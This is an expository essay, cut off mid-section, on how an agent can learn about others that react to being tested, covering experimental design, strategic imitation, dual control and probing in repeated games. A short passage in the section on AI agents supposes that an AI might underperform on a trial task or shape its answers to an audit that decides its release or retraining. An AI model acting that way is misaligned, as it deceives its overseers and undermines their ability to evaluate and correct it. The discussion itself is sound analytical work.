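# Learning about other agents when they react to being tested

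## What changes when the thing being tested can react

Agents routinely deal with others whose preferences, abilities or plans they cannot see. A buyer does not know the lowest price a seller would accept, and an employer does not know how well an applicant will do the job. They can learn more by experimenting, which means making an offer, asking a question or setting a task, and drawing conclusions from the response. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how to choose experiments, and it works best on things that cannot anticipate how the results will be used, such as chemicals and particle beams. Another agent may notice the experiment, guess its purpose, and choose its response based on the likely consequences.

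The *prober* is the agent that experiments, and the *target* is the agent it wants to learn about. A *probe* is any action, question or test that the prober chooses at least partly for what the response will reveal. A low opening offer counts as a probe even though it is also a real offer. The target's *type* is the hidden fact the prober wants to learn, such as what the target wants, what it can do or which strategy it follows. Game theorists have reasoned about types since John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how AI systems model one another, describes a type as a complete specification of behaviour that assigns a probability to each action the target might take next, given everything that has happened so far.

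### What one honest answer is worth

Suppose a target is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A answers yes to a certain question 90% of the time, and type B answers yes 10% of the time. The prober asks the question and hears yes. To update its belief using Bayes' rule, the prober multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would say yes, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

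$$p(\text{type} \mid \text{response}) \propto p(\text{type}) \times p(\text{response} \mid \text{type}, \text{probe})$$

For a yes, the products are 0.45 for type A and 0.05 for type B, so the probability of type A rises from 50% to 90%, while a no lowers it to 10%.

A prober usually compares probes by their *information gain*, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the type. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a 90–10 split has 0.47. The question above therefore takes the prober from 1 bit to 0.47 whichever answer it hears, a gain of 0.53 bits. When some answers reveal more than others, the prober averages the gains, weighting each by the probability of that answer. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods built on this idea. In the adaptive version, the experimenter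 picks the design with the highest information gain, runs it, updates by Bayes' rule and picks again. This works quickly with an honest target, since two yeses in a row put type A at nearly 99%.

### The assumption that fails

All of this depends on the last term in the formula, the probability of each response given the type and the probe, which the experimenter has to supply in advance. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the standard setup the same way, with an assumed likelihood linking the unknown and the design to the outcome. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the assumed model matches the process that generates the data.

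Imitation spoils the match. Suppose some type B targets answer exactly as type A would, saying yes 90% of the time, and the prober knows how many do so.

| Share of type B that imitates type A | How often type B says yes | Probability of type A after a yes | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Half | 50% | 64% | 0.15 bits |
| All | 90% | 50% | 0 bits |

The last row is a case of *pooling*, in which different types behave alike, so the prober cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. Asking again doesn't help, since a thousand yeses would still leave the prober at 50%. If half of type B imitates, and the same individuals do so every time, repeated yeses push the probability of type A towards two-thirds but never past it, because repeated questions soon expose the honest half of type B but not the imitators.

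A prober that doesn't know about the imitation does worse, because it goes on treating each yes as 90% evidence for type A. We can score its beliefs by how surprised it would be, in bits, to learn the true type. Without asking anything, it would face 1 bit of surprise. Asking the question and trusting the answer raises the average to 1.10 bits if half of type B imitates, and to 1.74 if all of type B does. If more than about 42% of type B imitates, the prober would have done better not to ask. Its own updating won't alert it to the mistake either, because its beliefs cannot express the possibility that its list of types is wrong, which Albrecht and Stone list as a weakness of reasoning by types.

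So with a strategic target the probability of a response depends on a further thing: what the target believes the prober will do with the answer. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write this dependence into a simple equation. A decision-maker observes some behaviour *x* and grants more of something the agent wants when *x* is higher. The agent then chooses

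$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where η is the agent's natural action, what it would do if nothing hung on it; β is how strongly the decision depends on *x*; γ is the agent's own talent or appetite for gaming; and *m* is how easy *x* is to manipulate in general. In one of their examples *x* is everything a search engine sees about a website and η is the site's real relevance. If rankings ignored *x*, the search engine would observe η directly. The more heavily rankings lean on *x*, the more they reward whoever is good at search engine optimisation.

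The differences in γ between agents matter because if every website inflated *x* by the same known amount, the search engine could subtract it. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives a case where such a correction works. An experimenter offers a subject a choice between a lottery and a sure sum, and raises the sum until the subject prefers it. If the subject knows that the offers stop at that point, and that the experimenter will pay out one of the choices at random, he gains by holding out for more than the lottery is worth to him. But under the paper's assumptions, the stopping point still rises with the subject's true taste for risk, so the experimenter can infer that taste from the stopping point. A distorted answer can be as informative as an honest one if different types of agent distort it to different values and the tester knows how they do so.

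### Three ways a probe changes its target

A job interview shows three separate effects, which are easy to run together because one question can have all of them.

The interview changes the applicant's situation. A hard opening question may rattle her, and a practice task may teach her something that helps with the next one. Control engineers say an action has a *dual effect* when it changes both a system's state and how much one can later know about the system. Medical researchers have looked for something similar in clinical trials. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual methods assume that taking a measurement does not affect later ones. Asking people questions seems to have little effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised comparisons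 covering more than 104,000 people and found a shift of 0.06 standard deviations in later behaviour. In the six studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the estimate was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. French and colleagues nonetheless name question-asking as one of the two areas with the most compelling evidence that measuring people changes them. The other is pedometers, which lead people to be more active, particularly when the wearer can read the step count.

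The applicant also learns about the employer from the interview. A question about weekend availability suggests weekend work. Economists study what actions reveal under the name *signalling*. In *Selling and Smooth-Talking*, Wilhelmy, Kleinmann and colleagues (2017) coded video of 153 real selection interviews and surveyed the applicants before and after. Applicants who noticed the interviewer promoting the organisation rated its prestige higher afterwards, and those who noticed the interviewer praising them left in a better mood and more confident about interviews. The second finding is as much about the applicant's own situation as about her view of the employer. Applicants reported both the interviewer's behaviour and their own reactions, so their general cheerfulness could explain part of the link.

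The interview also gives the applicant a reason to distort her answers, because a job depends on them. Bill, Melchers and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions*, distinguish faking, the conscious distortion of answers to score better, from honest impression management, which stresses real strengths. By earlier counts, up to 99% of applicants do one or the other. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* cites earlier work in which over 90% of applicants admitted to lying at least once in an interview. Since some applicants fake more than others, the distortion can change who ranks first, the same problem that a varying γ causes in Frankel and Kartik's equation.

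The best evidence that answers follow beliefs about the prober comes from Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Most people apparently believe that an AI values analytical thinking. In later studies the researchers manipulated this belief, using a ranking task that decided whether participants could join a paid research pool. When participants had to think of reasons why their idea of the algorithm might be wrong, they no longer presented themselves as more analytical than people facing a human assessor did. When they had to explain why the algorithm might consider emotion and intuition,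 they presented themselves as less analytical than that group. Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions and did the same task, so the differences in their answers came from their beliefs about the assessor.

The average shifts are small, but they can change who passes a cut-off. With a pass mark of 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Part of that figure presumably reflects ordinary inconsistency between two sittings.

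### Best response and commitment

In game theory, a self-interested target plays a *best response*, the action that gives it the highest expected payoff given what the prober does. Which action is best depends on how far ahead the target looks, and *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows with an example how much this matters.

A ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one. A poacher who meets the ranger loses 1. A type A poacher gains 3 from an unguarded attack on area 1 but only 1/3 from one on area 2, while type B gains 1 from an unguarded attack on either. If the ranger knew the type, she would spend three-quarters of her time in area 1 against type A, which holds that poacher to an average payoff of 0, and split her time evenly against type B. To find out the type, she can spend three-fifths of her time in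 area 1 and watch where the poacher attacks. If the poacher considers only that round, type A does best by attacking area 1 and type B by attacking area 2, so one observation reveals the type and gives the ranger a full bit of information.

Suppose the type A poacher knows how the ranger will use the observation. If he attacks area 2, she will conclude that he is type B and switch to the even split, under which he can attack area 1 for an average payoff of 1. He loses 0.8 by pretending in the round she observes, but more than recovers it in a single later round. His best response to the probe and the ranger's plan together is therefore to imitate type B, so the ranger learns nothing. Gan and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning in such games assumed the target's responses were truthful.

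The ranger can prevent this imitation through *commitment*, which means announcing a rule for testing or for using the results and being bound by it. She announces both patrols as before, but shifts the even split slightly towards area 1, so that a genuine type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, where he loses on average, so he does better by acting as type A. The shift means the ranger does 0.005 a round worse against type B, so she would rather undo it once she knows she is facing type B. If poachers expected her to do that, type A would go back to imitating.

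Frankel and Kartik reach a similar conclusion about data. Suppose a decision-maker repeatedly re-estimates how much weight *x* deserves as agents adjust, until the weight settles at, say, 0.7. She can make more accurate decisions by committing to a lower weight, perhaps 0.6. Agents then game less and *x* becomes more informative, so the best weight after the fact might be 0.75, but she has to stick to 0.6. A test is *incentive compatible* if the target does best by answering truthfully or trying its hardest. *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* (2015) applies this idea to experiments on competing agents, where the experiment itself becomes a game among them.

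### Where AI agents come in

An AI system that deals with other agents can face all three effects at once. Negotiation is the clearest example, and AI agents already negotiate with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* in December 2025, they made deals for both buyers and sellers in a marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. A low opening offer may end the talks, shows roughly what the buyer hopes to pay, and gives the seller a reason to overstate its lowest price. An agent working beside another may hand it a trial task. The task changes the shared work, gives the other agent a clue about which jobs will follow, and gives it a reason to perform poorly if it doesn't want those jobs. An auditor's question becomes part of the text an AI model responds to, and its wording can reveal that this is a test. If the result decides whether developers release or retrain the model, a model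 with any preference about that outcome has a reason to shape its answer.

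## Working out what a probe is worth

Information gain measures how much a prober can expect to learn from a probe, but not whether the knowledge is worth what the prober gives up to get it. A seller who quotes an absurd price to see how a buyer reacts may learn a lot but lose the sale. To decide whether to probe, the prober has to compare, on the same scale, what it loses by acting badly now with what it gains by acting better later. Control engineers worked out how to do this around 1960 for targets such as machines, which have no stake in the result.

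Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea and called it *dual control* because one action both controls a system and provides information about it. A driver on an icy road who touches the brake slows the car a little and also finds out how much grip the tyres have. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, separates accidental learning, a by-product of steering, from deliberate learning, which a controller plans for. A driver who brakes only for bends learns about the ice by accident, while one who brakes on an empty straight to test the grip is learning deliberately, or probing.

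### One round with an unknown response

Suppose a controller chooses an input *u*, and a machine responds with the output

$$y = bu + e$$

where *e* is random noise with a variance of 1. The controller wants an output of 1 but doesn't know *b*. Its belief about *b* is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, which leaves a 31% chance that *b* is negative and that a positive input pushes the output the wrong way. The noise adds 1 to the expected squared error whatever the controller does, so we can leave it out and count only the rest:

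$$(0.5u - 1)^2 + u^2$$

The first term is the error the controller would make if *b* were exactly 0.5. The second term comes from the controller's uncertainty about *b* and grows with the size of the input.

The simplest policy is *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if the best estimate were the truth. If *b* were 0.5, an input of 2 would be exactly right. That input makes the first term zero but the second 4, for an expected error of 4, while doing nothing gives an expected error of only 1. A controller shows *caution* when it holds back because it is unsure what its action will do. An input of 0.4 minimises the whole expression, with an expected error of 0.8. In general, if the belief has mean *m* and variance *P*, the cautious input is *m*/(*m*² + *P*), and the expected error is *P*/(*m*² + *P*).

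Caution is best for a single round, but the controller learns very little from it. One observation reduces the variance of *b* from 1 to 1/(1 + *u*²), because a larger input makes the effect of *b* easier to distinguish from the noise. An input of 0.4 leaves a variance of 0.86, while an input of 2 leaves 0.2. This dependence of the remaining uncertainty on the input is a simple example of the dual effect.

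Caution can even prevent nearly all learning. If the variance of *b* were 100 instead of 1, the cautious input would be about 0.005, and the observation would lower the variance only to 99.75. The controller would remain too uncertain to try the larger inputs that would teach it more. This is called the "turn-off phenomenon", a name that Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace to control research of the 1960s and later. The controller can escape by *probing*, which means choosing an action that is worse for the present round because it will reveal more.

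### Adding a second round

How much worse an action should the controller accept? That depends on what it will do with the knowledge, so the calculation has to start at the end. In the last round there is nothing left to learn for, so caution is optimal. The controller therefore knows what any final belief would cost it, and can choose its first input to minimise the error now plus the average error later. With more rounds it repeats this step backwards:

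$$J_t(m, P) = \min_u \Big\{ \text{expected error now} + \mathbb{E}\big[J_{t+1}(m', P')\big] \Big\}$$

Here *J* is the lowest total error the controller can expect from round *t* onwards, given its belief, and *m*′ and *P*′ are the mean and variance of that belief after the next observation. This is a dynamic programme, a method that breaks a long decision into single steps. Unusually, it runs over beliefs as well as physical states. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, points out that an optimal controller must use both what it knows now and what it knows about its future knowledge.

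The controller can work out *P*′ in advance because *P*′ depends only on the input. The estimate *m*′ depends on an output the controller hasn't seen yet, so the controller has to average over the values *m*′ might take. Before the first round, *m*′ has a normal distribution centred on 0.5, with a variance equal to the fall in the variance of *b*. After an input of 2, the estimate might be 1.4, in which case the controller can steer well and expects an error of only 0.09 in the second round. It might also be 0, in which case the best second input is 0 and the error is 1. Averaging over all the possible estimates gives an expected error of 0.39. A controller that assumed the estimate would stay at 0.5 would get 0.44, and so would undervalue what it learns from the first input.

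| First input | Error in round one | Variance of *b* afterwards | Error in round two | Total | Total if round two counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 (caution) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 8.3 |
| 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 8.0 |
| 1.27 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 2.27 | 6.9 |
| 2 (certainty equivalence) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 4.39 | 7.9 |

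With two equal rounds, the best first input is about 0.51. Compared with the cautious input, it raises the error by about 0.015 in round one and lowers it by about 0.029 in round two, a net improvement of less than 1% of the total. The gain is small because the cautious controller was already learning something by accident, and one more round gives little chance to use anything extra.

If the second round matters more, for instance because the controller must then keep a single setting for ten rounds, the best first input rises to about 1.27, and the controller should accept more than twice the cautious error in order to learn. Even certainty equivalence, which ignores learning, now does better than caution, because its oversized input happens to be informative. A given probe yields the same number of bits in both cases, so its value must come from the decisions that follow. MacRae (1972),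 in *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, makes this point about economic policy, arguing that learning has value only through better control later.

### Why exact answers are rare

A computer can easily solve the problem with two rounds and one unknown number, but even then no neat formula gives the best first input. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) study the same machine in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. They chose it because it has little in it besides the dual effect, and they note that the recursion still has no closed-form solution in general. Each step backwards averages a complicated function over the possible estimates and minimises the result, which leaves an even more complicated function for the next step.

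Computing the answer numerically also soon becomes infeasible. A normal belief about six unknown numbers takes 27 numbers to describe: six means and 21 variances and covariances. A table of the controller's possible beliefs, with just ten values for each of those numbers, would have 10²⁷ entries. Tse notes that if the belief doesn't stay normal, describing it may take a list of numbers that grows with every observation, or an infinite one.

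Engineers can solve one important family of problems exactly. If the controller knows how its inputs work and is unsure only about the current state of the system, the effects are linear, the noise is normal and the costs are quadratic, then certainty equivalence is optimal. The controller can subtract the known effect of each input, so no input makes the state easier to estimate than any other, which means there is no dual effect and no benefit from probing.

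Researchers long believed that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. Later work found an error in half of that argument, and Wang and colleagues explain why a controller may have no reason to probe even when its actions change what it will know. They consider problems in which certainty equivalence already minimises the immediate cost, and ask whether future costs depend on the information gained. In one of their examples, uncertainty adds nothing to the cost once the variance is below some threshold, so a controller already below that threshold has no reason to probe, even though it could still sharpen its estimate.

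The same reasoning implies that an optimal controller may never learn the true parameter values. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, analyse a decision-maker that acts forever but values later rewards less than earlier ones. Its beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the true values. Learning everything is optimal only in some cases.

### When planning to learn means probing less

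A controller that plans to learn does not always act more boldly than a cautious one. It does in the example above, where each round starts afresh. But in many systems the controller can correct an error in the next round if it leaves it uncorrected in this one, so expecting to know more later is a reason to wait.

MacRae found that planning for future learning can make the first input smaller, using a model where 70% of the state carries over from one round to the next. With four rounds and a variance of 0.5 for the unknown response, the first input in one version of the problem was 7 under certainty equivalence, 4.02 under caution, and 3.15 when the controller also planned for future learning. The controller would learn something anyway, so it did better to start with a smaller input and make up the difference once it had a better estimate of its effect. When MacRae raised the initial variance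 to 2, planning for learning no longer reduced the first input below the cautious level in any version. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, likewise concluded that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty about the unknown coefficient is large.

MacRae used an approximation that keeps the estimate of *b* fixed while planning, which undervalued learning in the example above. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a reason to think that this approximation did not cause MacRae's result. They searched for the true optimum in seven versions of a similar two-round problem, simulating each candidate input 10,000 times. In two versions, the optimal first input was smaller than the one chosen by a rule that allowed for present uncertainty but did not plan on learning, but the difference in cost was under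 0.3% in both.

Probing matters a lot when the controller doesn't know which direction to push, as in one of the seven versions, where its best estimate of *b* was zero. Certainty equivalence and caution both gave an input of 0, so the controller learned nothing, and the average cost was 24.1. The optimal first input was 1.67, which cut the average cost to 17.6. Pushing in either direction would reveal the sign of *b*, which the controller could then use.

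### Practical approximations

Engineers can't compute exact solutions, so they build controllers that account for only part of the value of learning. In the early 1970s, Tse, Bar-Shalom and a colleague developed a controller that looks ahead along a single path for each possible input. It works out what it would do after that input if its estimates were correct, then estimates how much worse the remaining uncertainty would make the outcome along that path. It chooses the input with the best estimated outcome after this adjustment.

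Tse tested this on a guidance problem with six unknown parameters, in which the controller had 20 steps to bring the system to a target. Over 20 simulated runs, the average loss was 114 with certainty equivalence, 14 with the dual controller, and 6 with a controller that knew the parameters. The dual controller used more effort early on, when it had the most time to use what it learned. On a harder task, in which the controller had to hit a point instead of a surface, the loss with certainty equivalence was slightly lower than on the first task, at 104, because the controller was forced to use larger inputs and so learned more by accident.

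All 20 runs used the same true parameter values, and the problem suited probing unusually well. Bar-Shalom later split the estimated cost of each problem into a part that would exist without uncertainty, a part that calls for caution and a part that probing could reduce. In the guidance problem, the part that probing could reduce was about 80% of the cost. In a small model of the US economy, caution dominated, and in a larger model built from the same data, uncertainty hardly mattered. Approximating the value of information can also be worse than leaving it out. The approximate dual controller did worse than the rule that ignored future learning in six of the seven two-round problems, and better only in the one where the estimate of *b* was zero.

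A more common shortcut is to add a bonus for information to the immediate objective. The controller then minimises

$$\text{expected error now} - \lambda \times \text{information gain}$$

where λ sets how much error it will accept for each bit. In the example, an input *u* yields ½ log₂(1 + *u*²) bits about *b*, which is 0.11 bits at 0.4 and 1.16 bits at 2. With the right λ this one-step rule gives the same first input as the full calculation. But the right λ is about 0.5 when the two rounds count equally and about 3 when the second counts tenfold. The formula gives no help in choosing it, so the designer has to supply the very thing that the dynamic programme would have worked out.

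Some methods avoid choosing a weight between performance and learning. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), the controller tries to reach an unknown operating point. The expected squared distance to that point is the squared distance to the controller's best guess plus the variance of the guess. Both terms are in the same units, so the controller can minimise their sum directly, which rewards both moving towards the guess and improving it.

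Many recent controllers use *model predictive control*: they plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, and plan again with the new observation. The dual version also forecasts how each plan would change the controller's beliefs. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies this to a car joining a line of traffic. Because future observations are uncertain, the controller averages over those its planned actions might produce. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) gives priority to safety. Its controller first finds an acceptable path, then looks for the most informative inputs that keep the system close to it. The limit on how far the system may move from that path replaces an explicit weight on information.

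Designers of such systems have usually had to derive a new information bonus for each kind of model and each way of updating beliefs. In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a single bonus that covers many of these cases. They use *directed information*, which measures how much information one sequence gives about another when the prediction at each step uses only what came before. They prove that the usual bonus, based on information gain, is a special case that assumes, among other things, that the controller's belief stays fixed while it plans. This matters when a plan includes several probes. In the example, the usual bonus for two inputs of 2 is 2.3 bits, but together they yield only 1.6 because the second mostly repeats what the first revealed. The general bonus can account for this overlap, though the paper's experiments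 use the special case.

Two of those experiments are chases, in which an evader tries to escape a pursuer while learning the pursuer's goal. Giving more weight to information made the evader's estimates more accurate and improved its predictions of movements it hadn't seen. Palafox and colleagues still leave the designer to choose the weight λ. In every test, the evader also started with the right form of model and had to learn only its parameters.

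### A target with no interests

The pursuer in those chases has a goal but follows a fixed rule for reaching it. When the evader swerves to see what the pursuer will do, the pursuer responds as it would to any other swerve. In this respect it is like *b*, a number that stays the same whether the controller pushes to steer or to learn. The controller can therefore work out in advance how likely each response is, and a probe's only downside is the error it causes at the time. Learning more about *b* can't make the controller worse off on average, because it can always ignore what it learns.

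Neither guarantee holds when the target cares about the outcome, as the poacher who posed as another type did. An opponent with a memory may also treat the prober differently after a single probe. When valuing a probe, the prober then has to subtract any harm from how the target will use it, and the dynamic programme has no term for that.

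## When one probe can change the target for good

The missing term is the target's memory. Game theorists often study its effects in the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does, so a selfish player has reason to cooperate only if its partner will respond to that in later rounds.

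### What a test defection costs

Suppose the prober values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now. Its partner is either an unconditional cooperator, which always cooperates, or a grudger, which cooperates until the prober defects once and then defects forever. The two types behave identically as long as the prober cooperates, but a single defection would reveal the partner's type one round later.

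Cooperating throughout is worth 30 points with either type (3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on). If the prober defects as a test, it should keep defecting, because from then on this earns more against both types. It gets 50 points in total from an unconditional cooperator. From a grudger it gets 5 points and then 1 a round, which is worth 14. If *p* is the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the test pays when

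$$50p + 14(1-p) > 30$$

which means *p* must be above about 44%. Waiting doesn't help, since cooperation teaches the prober nothing. If the test is worth running at all, it is worth running at once.

Now suppose the partner either cooperates unconditionally or plays *tit for tat*, which means it cooperates first and then copies whatever the prober did in the previous round. The prober can defect once, then cooperate in the next round while it waits to see the response. Against an unconditional cooperator, the prober gets 5 points, then 3, then 5 in every later round, worth 48.2 in total. Against tit for tat, it gets 5, then 0 as the partner retaliates, then 3 in every later round because the partner copies its return to cooperation. That is worth 29.3, only 0.7 less than if the prober had never defected, so the test is worthwhile if *p* is above about 4%. If the prober also defected in the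 second round, tit for tat would retaliate again, and the threshold would be about 10%.

The table shows the two cases when *p* is 20%.

| Partner if not an unconditional cooperator | Information gain | Value of always cooperating | Value of testing | Test pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grudger | 0.72 bits | 30 | 21.2 | 44% |
| Tit for tat | 0.72 bits | 30 | 33.1 | 4% |

Both tests yield the same information because either one identifies the partner for certain. A controller that added a fixed bonus for each bit of information would give both tests the same bonus, even though one may end cooperation permanently. The difference is larger for a more patient prober. If the prober valued the next round at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 49% with a grudger but fall to 0.5% with tit for tat, because provoking tit for tat loses about one point however long the game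 lasts.

A prober rarely knows which kind of retaliation to expect. With *p* at 20%, the test stops being worthwhile once more than about 23% of retaliating partners are grudgers. Whether to test therefore depends heavily on how long partners hold a grudge, which the prober can't learn by cooperating.

### Looking ahead through models of the target

Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to Explore your Opponent's Strategy (almost) Optimally*, designed an agent that does this kind of calculation itself. It keeps a *mixed opponent model*, a probability distribution over possible strategies, and scores each action by its long-run contribution to both expected payoff and knowledge of the opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe how a strategy can be represented as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. A grudger moves from a cooperating state to a defecting state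 when the prober defects, and never returns. Tit for tat has the same two states but can move back. By following each machine several rounds ahead, the prober can work out that one defection permanently ends cooperation with a grudger but only briefly interrupts it with tit for tat.

Carmel and Markovitch had earlier found, in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), that exploration could significantly improve the results of an agent that models its opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their lookahead strategy then did better than other exploration methods in the same game, and they wrote about the subject again in *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999). The strategy protects the prober only from traps that its models contain. If no model in the distribution responds to a defection by defecting forever, the prober will expect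 a test defection to do little harm, however far ahead it looks.

An agent that plans only one round ahead can do very badly even against a forgiving partner. In tuning runs for Mahadew and Shock (2026), *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, such an agent averaged 1.04 points a round against tit for tat, barely more than the score for mutual defection. With a three-round horizon it averaged 2.96, because its planning accounted for tit for tat returning its cooperation.

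Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the same reasoning in Bayesian form. Their agent's belief *b* covers the rules and payoffs of the game, the strategies that other agents may be using, the current state, and as much of the history as it needs to predict their next actions. When the payoffs are known, the value of an action *a* in a repeated game is

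$$Q(a, b) = \sum_{a'} \Pr(a' \mid b)\,\big[\,r(a, a') + \gamma V(b')\,\big]$$

where *a*′ is the other agent's action, *r* is the payoff, γ is the discount factor and *V*(*b*′) is the value of acting as well as possible from the updated belief onwards. This has the form of the dual control recursion, but the updated belief now includes what the prober has just done. If the target is likely to hold that against it, *V*(*b*′) is lower, and the harm counts against the probe.

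Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One looks one belief update ahead. The other samples five possible games, solves each, and raises an action's estimated value by what the agent would gain from learning its true value. This gain is zero unless the knowledge would change the agent's choice.

In their main test, two players each choose one of three actions. Both get 10 points on average if they both choose the first or both choose the third, and 2 if they both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both lose 20. All other combinations score 0. Algorithms that steer players towards the best outcome reached it in nearly all of the 30 runs, but lost so many points getting there that the Bayesian agents scored higher overall. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agents that looked one update ahead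 settled for the safe 2 points in 16 of the 30 runs. When the penalty was 100 and the agents started with good information about the payoffs, both kinds of Bayesian agent settled for the safe outcome in over 70% of runs. An agent that weighs the points it could lose while learning may therefore choose a safe outcome and never find the best one.

When the discount factor was 0.75, a general-purpose learning algorithm did better than the Bayesian agents that used sampling. The experiments also left out the feature that matters most for irreversible probes, because each Bayesian agent assumed that its own actions had no effect on how often the other agent would choose each action. Such an agent would expect a grudger to keep cooperating after a defection.

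A target that is itself learning may not have a fixed strategy to model. Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, address this by measuring how an opponent changes. They split each agent into a part that experiments and a part that plays. The experimenting part takes an action, lets the opponent learn from it, and records the rewards as the opponent keeps updating its strategy. It then scores the whole sequence as

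$$R = r_1 + \eta r_2 + \eta^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where η sets how much later reactions count, and the playing part trains on these scores. Suppose a defection earns 5 now but makes the opponent defect for the next two steps, so that the sequence is 5, 1, 1, while cooperation yields 3, 3, 3. Cooperation scores higher if η is above about 0.62.

Two agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and earned more on average than agents trained by other reinforcement learning methods. But they could provoke each other in a separate phase, and the parts of the agents that played the game didn't bear the consequences. Few targets outside a simulation would offer such a phase.

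### Regret and the road not taken

Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned. The ordinary version, called *external regret*, assumes that the other player would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Suppose the prober defects against a grudger in all 100 rounds. The grudger cooperates once and then defects 99 times, so without discounting the prober earns 5 + 99 = 104 points. No fixed policy would have earned more against those moves, so the prober's external regret is zero, even though it would have earned 300 points by cooperating throughout.

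*Policy regret* counts how the other player would have reacted to the alternative. In the example it is 196 points, and it grows by 2 in every further round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued for this measure because external regret becomes inadequate when an opponent adapts, and *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) adds that external regret has no natural interpretation in that case. If *f* gives the target's behaviour after any sequence of policies, and *V* is the learner's expected payoff in a round, the two measures after *T* rounds are

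$$\text{external regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V\big(\pi, f(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)\big) - V\big(\pi_t, f(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)\big) \Big]$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V\big(\pi, f(\pi, \dots, \pi)\big) - V\big(\pi_t, f(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)\big) \Big]$$

External regret and policy regret differ only in the target's behaviour in the first term. External regret uses the behaviour of a target shaped by the learner's own choices, while policy regret uses the behaviour of a target that has only ever faced the alternative policy π.

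A prober can avoid policy regret against a grudger by never defecting, but no strategy avoids it against every target. Arora and colleagues proved this for targets with unlimited memory, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended the argument to games with many states. Suppose a learner chooses between left and right, and is at least as likely to open with left as with right. We can then construct a target that reacts only to the opening move. The learner scores 0 points in every round if it opens with left, whatever it does afterwards, and 1 point in every round if it opens with right.

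A learner that opens with left has zero external regret, because the target it faces gives no points for any action. But if it had played right in every round, it would have earned a point each time, so its policy regret equals the number of rounds. Because the learner opens with left at least half the time, its average policy regret is at least half the number of rounds. Exploration can't help, because only the first choice matters, and the learner makes it before knowing anything about the target.

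This is a worst case, in which the target's designer knows how the learner will start. A simpler trap works without that knowledge on any learner that tries both actions. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example in which the learner loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action, whichever that is. Once it tries the other action, it loses 1 in every later round.

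Poland and Hutter respond by judging the learner against what other strategies could achieve from its current situation. This fairly tests how well the learner copes with past damage, but it can't show whether the learner should have risked that damage, because every strategy in the comparison starts after the damage is done.

### What a limited memory makes possible

If a target forgets, the prober can recover from a probe by waiting. Suppose the target's behaviour depends only on the prober's last *m* policies, including the current one. When the prober uses the same policy for the *m*th round in a row, the target responds as if it had never seen any other.

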